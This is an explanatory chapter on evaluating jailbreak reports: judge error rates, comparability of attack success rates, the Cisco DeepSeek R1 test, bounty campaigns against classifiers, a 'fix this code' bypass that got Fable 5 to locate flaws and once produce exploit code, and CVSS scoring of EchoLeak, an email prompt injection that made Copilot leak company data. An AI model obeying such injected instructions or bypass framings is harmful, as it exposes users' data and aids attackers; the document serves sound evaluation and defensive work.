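A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and the judge flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The observed success rate is therefore 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and only about 28% of the flagged attempts are real successes.

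Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the observed one: true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). When successes are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the result substantially. If the tester assumes 4% instead of 5%, the corrected figure becomes 3.1%, and at 6% it becomes 0.9%. When an attack seldom works, having people read every flagged answer is more reliable than any correction.

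Repeated attempts make a false positive much more likely. If the false-positive rate is 5% per attempt, a model that refuses everything has a 40% chance of at least one false positive in ten attempts at a goal. That alone could produce the 40% headline in the worked example. Over 100 attempts, the chance is above 99%.

Real judges can be worse than the one in this example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. A classifier built for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose models, told to act as judges, flagged 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. Gao's figures imply that the classifier would have reported a success rate of about 53% and the three models 36%, 8% and 3%, compared with 45%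 from the human labels. The choice of judge can therefore change the reported success rate from 3% to 53% on the same answers. The three models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their results may not hold for today's best models.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed, so a full correction also divides by the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags. Precision also depends on how often the attack works. On a sample in which nearly half the answers were harmful, 83.5% of the HarmBench classifier's flags were correct. Gao's numbers imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. At that error rate, about 11% of the classifier's flags would be correct on a model that complies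 only 2% of the time.

Even that assumes the judge makes the same errors on new material. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested this with 6,642 answers from four models, most of them produced under attack. One automated judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, but human raters judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging several judges did not help much, since on some goals nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the results apply only to flagged answers, which are the ones a success rate counts.

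Schwinn and colleagues also found that correcting for the judge's precision could reverse a ranking of attacks. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each goal, so the judge has many chances to flag a failed attempt as a success. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

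A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system was safer. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its error rates separately for each model and each attack.

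### Why rates from different reports rarely compare

A success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal, under a stated definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things and each does so accurately. They found that reports on jailbreaks often compare rates that estimate things that aren't comparable, which is like calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one.

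One of their examples is a paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the attack that scored 31%, the researchers spent 500 steps refining text to add to each request, then generated one answer. For the other, they generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. If each try has even a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better. A fairer one would have allowed both attacks 392 tries.

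Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent each of 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But anyone who reports a best-of-50 success rate for a jailbreak should also report the rate for sending the plain request 50 times.

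The choice of requests can make a model look unsafe when it isn't. One of the same 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to break developers' rules on political activity, and the original study presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure by OpenAI's models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. Comparing success rates across categories can also mislead, since one category may contain much easier requests than another.

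Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In results cited from another team, a judge based on fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Some developers publish a different measure. OpenAI scores its conversational jailbreak tests by whether the answers meaningfully help someone do harm, so its scores can't be compared with attack success rates.

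The measured failure rate also depends on the form of the attack. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on about 34%. In conversations, GPT-5.4 failed more often than Nova 2 Lite, at 24.68% compared with 7.89%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. A buyer who knew only a model's name and one percentage could have chosen badly. But the two tests also differed in size, with 2,006 single prompts per model and only about 97 conversations. Cisco's team also selected prompts that were likely to succeed, so none of these rates estimates how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

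Attacker effort is the hardest thing to equalise. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, each allowed the same number of queries against one open model. Human experts found 12 vulnerabilities and the team's own automated search found 47. The team had an obvious interest in that result, but any count of findings depends on who searches and how.

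The most informative comparisons change only one factor, as the MLCommons tests did by using plain and jailbroken versions of the same requests. Maple and colleagues call the drop in safe responses under jailbreaks the Resilience Gap. It was negative for three of the five larger models, meaning the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Errors by the judges could also have contributed. Explaining even a well-controlled rate can require reading the transcripts.

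### Cisco's 100% on DeepSeek R1

In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. On 31 January Cisco, which sells a security product called AI Defense, published a test of R1 conducted with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. Their headline result was a 100% attack success rate.

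The researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. They counted a request as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it, so the success rate was a percentage of requests rather than attempts. They set the temperature to zero to make the results reproducible, and verified the jailbreaks using automatic refusal detection with human oversight. The assessment cost less than $50. According to SecurityWeek, they ran the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

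This was good evidence that R1's own safeguards did little to stop a cheap automated search. Because the 50 requests were a random sample, the result is also evidence about the other 350. The attack succeeded on all 50, which gives a 95% interval of 93% to 100% for the success rate. Cisco disclosed the benchmark, the sample size, the temperature and how it defined its success rate, which is more than many company reports disclose.

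Cisco's post does not state how many attempts the algorithm made for each goal or how R1 responded to the plain requests, so readers can't tell whether R1 complied at once or after many tries, or whether a jailbreak was needed at all. Press coverage confused goals with attempts. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had attacked R1 with "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts", as if each were a single ready-made attack. Cisco's statement that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt" is easy to misread in the same way. Cisco also described the successes as affirmative answers, but an affirmative answer may be wrong or useless to a criminal.

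The comparison with other models was weaker than the headline suggested. The test showed a large gap between R1 and the two best-defended models, but it did not show that R1 was uniquely unsafe. Futurism reported a 96% attack success rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 in the same test. On 50 goals, that is two fewer successes than for R1, and chance could easily explain the difference. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The confidence intervals for these two rates, 16% to 40% and 24% to 50%, are far below R1's but overlap each other.

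Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The study could not test this. Llama 3.1, which was not a reasoning model, did almost as badly, and o1, which was a reasoning model, did better than Claude. DeepSeek may instead have put little work into refusals. Researchers would have to compare versions of one model trained in different ways to separate these explanations.

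Later findings have supported the main result. Futurism reported that Adversa AI, another security company, also found R1 very easy to jailbreak. Much later, FAR.AI tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Its report, *Security Stress Test*, gives success rates of 98% to 100% for attackers with little skill. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. These tests used other goals and another model, so they don't confirm Cisco's exact figure, but they make it unlikely that the figure was a fluke of 50 requests. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang have since warned that a success rate from single prompts may be an insufficient basis for security decisions.

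### Red-teaming hours and claims of robustness

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A developer's report that red-teamers failed needs the same checks as a report that they succeeded: what counted as a success, how many attempts the red-teamers made, and who they were.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for a set of classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited outsiders to attack the classifiers through a bounty programme that paid up to $35,000. Participants received eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get the model to answer them all. A grading model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and an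 answer passed if it earned at least half as many points for detail as the other model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, nobody got passing answers to all eight questions.

One attack got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions after 30 hours of work. The paper openly reports this as a high-risk vulnerability. Whether it was also a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. The headline requires all eight answers, but a footnote defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on a majority of the questions in a domain. By that definition, the result would arguably be one universal jailbreak instead of none.

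The figure of 198,000 attempts measures participants' activity. If Anthropic's classifiers refused more than 5% of a participant's queries, Anthropic counted all of that participant's queries as attempts. Attackers also typically send many small variations of one idea, so the attempts are not independent tests. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 3/n rule and conclude that the next attempt has less than a 1 in 66,000 chance of producing a universal jailbreak.

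Anthropic's comparison with its older defences has the same weakness. It found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and one in 198,000 against the new one, so the rate per query fell by almost three-quarters. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none if they occurred at random. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between the two campaigns. The new system may well be stronger, but these counts alone don't establish that.

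Hours are a rough measure too. Anthropic estimates them from its usage logs by counting short blocks of time in which participants were active. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that participants in an earlier campaign were active for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours and warned that this might make it too high.

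The bigger uncertainty is the skill of the people who spent the hours. Bounty participants had already sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of Anthropic's defences, also without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Since the bounty found none in a system that experts could break, the best available reading of the same result for its successor is that most skilled amateurs will fail but a determined expert team may succeed.

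The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates the same point. OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI also states that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside tests. That claim doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak, and blocking known attacks is little evidence that the safeguards would block new ones.

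The result of six hours of attacks on GPT-5.5 does not refute the result of 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, because the two tests involved different companies, models and subjects. CNAS also notes that a stronger automated attack method appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic's campaign had ended. The institute's quick jailbreak of Fable 5 covered only single exchanges at first, and extending it to multi-step tasks took days. Robustness claims go out of date even when the defences stay the same, because attackers improve.

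Hours of effort are more informative when one team attacks several systems with similar methods. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. Both models could be broken, so they would have scored the same on a simple count of universal jailbreaks. The extra effort matters because it excludes attackers with less time or skill.

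### A minimum reporting line

A rate can be useful on its own if the sentence around it contains enough detail. For the worked example at the start of this section, it could read:

> On [model, version and date], the attack succeeded on 20 of 50 goals (40%, 95% interval 28% to 54%) within ten attempts each, and on 40 of all 500 attempts (8%). Plain requests succeeded on 1 of the 50 goals within ten attempts. We drew the goals at random from [named set]. An automated judge flagged 63 answers, and two people read them all and confirmed 40 under [stated rule]. They also read 100 unflagged answers and found no missed successes. One specialist developed the attack in six hours.

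The other items in the evidence record can go in an appendix. If the attack used a different prompt for each goal, the line should include that fact, because readers will otherwise assume that one prompt worked for all 20.

A claim of robustness needs the attackers' skill, tools and rewards in place of the interval, together with the best result that anyone achieved. For Anthropic's test, an accurate version would be:

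Bounty participants, paid up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. None got answers to all eight that an automated grader scored as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attack met this standard on more than five questions. Outside experts had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version of the system that bounty participants had failed to break.

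## Comparing a finding with what attackers could already do

A jailbreak can work on every attempt and still add no risk. If it makes a model explain something that a free model will explain to anyone, an attacker has no reason to use it. Capability gain is what a successful attack gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already available. Measuring it requires giving those tools and models the same task.

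Under the draft criteria in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a jailbreak scores low for capability gain if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing, and high if it can significantly speed up even experts. For much the same reason, CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry.

### Designing the comparison

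Suppose a jailbreak gets a strong model to look for security flaws in program code, which its safeguards normally prevent. A tester hides 20 flaws in newly written code and gives that code to several tools, with these invented results:

| Tool | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Strong model, plain request | 0 (it refuses) |
| Strong model, with the jailbreak | 16 |
| Strong model, safeguards switched off | 19 |
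| Weaker public model, plain request | 13 |
| Ordinary vulnerability scanner | 7 |
| Weaker model and scanner combined | 14 |

The jailbreak clearly defeats the safeguards, since the number of flaws found rises from 0 to 16. But an attacker could already find 14 flaws with the weaker model and the scanner. If all 14 are among the 16, the capability gain is two flaws, and a report that compared only the first two rows would overstate that gain eightfold. The two extra flaws could also be due to chance. If the jailbroken model and the other tools were equally good, each flaw that only one side found would be equally likely to have been found by either, so the jailbroken model would have found both one time in four.

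Testers should also give each tool the same number of tries and the same hints. Telling only the weaker model which line contains the flaw will hide the jailbreak's advantage. Each tool should get the prompt that suits it best, because an attacker who switches models can also change the wording. If the weaker model needs its own jailbreak, the comparison should include the effort of finding one.

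If all the flaws in a test are easy, every tool finds all of them, and the test can't detect an advantage that would appear on harder code. Published flaws may also be in a model's training data, so the model could recall them rather than find them. The best test set therefore consists of new code with flaws of varying difficulty, including some that only the strong model finds when its safeguards are off.

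Specialists should grade how useful each output is without knowing which tool produced it, and estimate how much more work it would take to turn it into an attack. Sometimes the gain is speed. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, says in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) that people or models will expose vulnerabilities eventually and that AI just does it faster. A timed trial can measure this by giving some participants the jailbroken model and others ordinary tools, then comparing how many finish and how long they take.

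A comparison also needs a date, because weaker models improve. Some alternatives are also more permanent than others, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall a scanner or an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded.

### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so a jailbreak that released this ability through Fable 5 would greatly increase what attackers could do.

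The government knew the release was coming. A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved it. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes the weaker claim that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing member, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening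 and the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of what happened on Friday conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* quotes a post by the White House adviser David Sacks that gives the administration's version. Sacks wrote that the "highly credible trusted partner" had come forward with a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to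 fix it or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. US rules treat giving access to a foreign national in the country as an export, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide.

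Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a great deal to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was already fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. Amazon shared Anthropic's financial interest, having invested at least $13 billion in the company.

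### What the Amazon researchers tested

Amazon's paper is not public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her view. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper.

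By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 produced repairs. The researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, a process that involved several manual steps.

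Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model's repairs might help an attacker by showing where the flaws are, since the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that further work could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. She also said the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software.

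Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain the repair and write a test for it, and she argues that blocking such requests would make any model worse at defence. That is a good argument against banning the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws, then looked for them when the researchers changed the request. Anthropic later called the technique a bypass and disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had not mentioned that code.

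Testing on known or planted flaws limits what anyone can conclude about danger. Known flaws are already public, and planted ones exist only in the researchers' files, so finding either gives an attacker little direct help. They are a good substitute for the undiscovered flaws an attacker would want only if they are as hard to find. Anthropic described the flaws it saw as minor and relatively simple.

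According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that hiring Moussouris might have inflamed tensions because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics are irrelevant to whether she described the test correctly. A better reason to be cautious about her summary is that a company with a stake in the outcome chose her as its reviewer, and outsiders can't compare the summary with the paper.

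About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce the results, and that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris, a signatory, acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper. They are therefore credible about what other models can do in daily work, but not about what Amazon found. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 also contradicts their claim about Mythos-class models.

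### Anthropic's retest

On 30 June, Anthropic published a comparison that should have been part of the dispute from the start. It reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. It named eight of the tested models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

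If the retest was fair, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. Fable 5 also did not find several flaws and chain them into an attack without human help, which, as Kahn notes, had made Mythos famous.

However, a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't show what a much stronger model would add. We don't yet know whether the repair request would also work on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. A tester could collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, then ask Fable 5 to fix the code. If Fable 5 repaired them, the technique would provide something that weaker models don't. If it missed them, or the classifiers intervened, Anthropic's view would be much better supported. Amazon's researchers ran Mythos and Opus alongside Fable 5, so their paper may contain part of the answer, but Moussouris doesn't report how the three compared.

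Anthropic has not published the prompts for its retest, the number of tries, the total number of models or the identity of the graders. It also hasn't said whether the weaker models had to search for the flaws or received hints about where to look. Amazon's code samples and success rates remain private, and so do the details of what the other companies told officials. The government has published no technical assessment of the finding.

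According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be valuable support because the same department imposed the controls, but CAISI does not appear to have published the verdict or the tests behind it. Strong safeguards also make bypasses rare and hard to develop, but their strength is not evidence of how much a particular bypass helps an attacker.

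The administration's case doesn't depend on an impressive demonstration. An official told Axios that other models were not considered national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that if Fable 5's safeguards are easy to jailbreak, the risks could be as large as those that prompt government intervention with other technologies. On this view, a bypass within two days of release was a warning about everything behind the safeguards, regardless of what it had exposed so far. That could justify a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker justification for an open-ended order with no stated basis, issued before anyone had published a test on harder tasks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that two weeks later OpenAI delayed the full release of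 GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

Amazon has explained very little. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask it for advice on security risks, but did not confirm that it had tested the model. The nearest thing to an official account is AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business. Herzog writes that the safeguards' main purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that the latest version of Fable 5 gives them no significant new security capabilities. She does not describe the original test or say that the first version failed this standard.

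To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which supports part of Moussouris's warning about harm to defenders. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit, so the classifier changes little for an attacker looking for the flaws in Amazon's report. It could matter for harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published evidence that the technique worked on those.

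The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach the wrong users. According to Thomas and colleagues, he kept the right to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His stated reason does not show whether the original finding was serious. Meanwhile, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon and others and opened a new channel for jailbreak reports.

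### Which AI flaws attackers have exploited

Attackers may not use a flaw even if it gives them a new capability, perhaps because older methods are easier. Expel, which sells security monitoring, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors and puts "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2%.

That percentage is less reliable than it appears. Expel examined ten tools in detail and counted 33 CVEs with evidence of exploitation among the 770 in its summary table. Dividing 33 by 770 gives about 4.3%, close to the published figure, while dividing by all 1,250 would give 2.6%. The 33 also look like a selection. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three exploited CVEs and the tenth, Langflow, has six, which is unlikely in a full count and matches the number of "top" CVEs that Expel chose to describe for each tool.

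Expel's definition of evidence is also broad. It includes news of attacks, published demonstrations and high scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. The demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but neither they nor the scores establish that one has happened. The data come from Expel's own tracking, and its post does not list all the CVEs, so outsiders can't check the count. The post also gives inconsistent totals for LangChain, with 82 CVEs in the summary table and 55 in the text.

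The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter record, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Expel lists eleven AI-related entries in it. If all eleven are among the 1,250 CVEs that Expel tracks, about 0.9% of those CVEs are confirmed to have been exploited. CISA added one of the eleven in May 2025 and the other ten between March and 19 August 2026. Attacks may have become more common, or investigators may have started examining AI software more closely.

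High EPSS scores and confirmed attacks overlap only partly. One Langflow flaw in CISA's catalogue has an EPSS score of 17%, while a flaw in Gradio, a library for building web pages around models, has a score of 85% and is not among Expel's eleven. This doesn't make either score wrong, since some flaws with a 17% chance of exploitation are expected to be exploited. The scores help an administrator decide what to repair first, but they don't show whether an attack has already occurred.

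Six of the eleven entries are for Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and two are for LiteLLM, which passes requests to different companies' models. The others are for Ray, MLflow and Trivy. Organisations can install all of these programs on their own machines, and none is a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The faults Expel describes are mostly familiar from other software: missing login checks, database commands hidden in user input, and malicious code slipped into a trusted product. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that attackers exploit ordinary bugs in AI software, but it contains almost no information about how often they use jailbreaks.

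### Why silence about hosted products proves little

CISA's catalogue covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, which most jailbreaks of hosted models never receive. Attacks on hosted products are also harder for outsiders to see. When someone breaks into a company's Langflow server, the company and its security contractors can examine the machine, but the evidence of a hosted model's jailbreak is in the developer's logs, which the developer may have commercial or legal reasons to keep private. The eventual victim may find malicious code on a computer without any sign that a model helped to write it.

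The effect of this difference can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before any news, that attackers have exploited a flaw, and let d be the probability that such an attack would become public. If no attack has become public, the probability that one has happened is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%. If 80% of attacks on self-hosted software become public, silence lowers the probability to about 17%. If only 10% of attacks on a hosted product become public, silence lowers it only to about 47%. These values of d are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones. But a reader who gives silence the same weight in both cases will be far too confident that hosted products haven't been attacked.

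Rumours of attacks are just as hard to check. During the Fable 5 dispute, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the issue of Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic could have searched its 30-day store of Fable 5 conversations for the technique and published how many accounts had used it before the shutdown. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because programmers routinely ask models to fix code, and an attacker with a stolen copy of a company's software could send the same request as the engineer who wrote the software.

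## Scoring agent exploits with CVSS and its extensions

An agent exploit usually causes harm that CVSS covers, such as exposing private files or changing records. Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, calls CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings, but not for AI safety ones, in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. But a CVSS score depends on who took part in an attack and where the damage occurred, which are harder to judge for an agent than for an ordinary program.

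### How the base score works

CVSS 3.1 calculates its base score from eight metrics. Four describe how difficult the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), what access rights the attacker needs, and whether another person has to take part (user interaction). Three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads from the flawed component to something under separate security control.

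Each answer has a fixed number. For the three kinds of harm, high is 0.56, low is 0.22 and none is 0. The formula combines them so that a second kind of harm adds less than the first:

harm = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × harm, and the score is impact + exploitability. If the scope is changed, the impact is 7.52 × (harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (harm − 0.02)¹⁵, and the score is 1.08 × (impact + exploitability). CVSS caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, and a flaw that does no harm scores 0. Scores from 4.0 are Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical.

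Version 4.0 replaced this formula with a lookup table. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from their rankings. The new version also replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, considers this change especially important for agents. User interaction can now be rated none, passive or active. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target system that the attacker can't fully control.

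### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could send someone an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot would follow if it retrieved the email to answer a question. Copilot would then leak company data to the attacker. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

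GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces two CVSS 3.1 assessments of EchoLeak. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (High). Both judged that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or user interaction. They also agreed that the harm was high for confidentiality and none for availability. They differed on scope, which Microsoft rated as changed and the NVD as unchanged, and on harm to integrity, which Microsoft rated as low and the NVD as none.

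Microsoft's score works out as follows:

harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ = 4.717

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3

Changing one answer at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change to Microsoft's answers | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 | Critical |
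| No harm to integrity | 8.6 | High |
| Scope unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | High |
| High attack complexity | 7.5 | High |
| Low harm to confidentiality | 7.2 | High |
| Scope unchanged and no harm to integrity (the NVD's answers) | 7.5 | High |

Any one of these changes would remove the Critical label. If the NVD had also decided that the attack required user interaction, its score would have been 6.5 (Medium).

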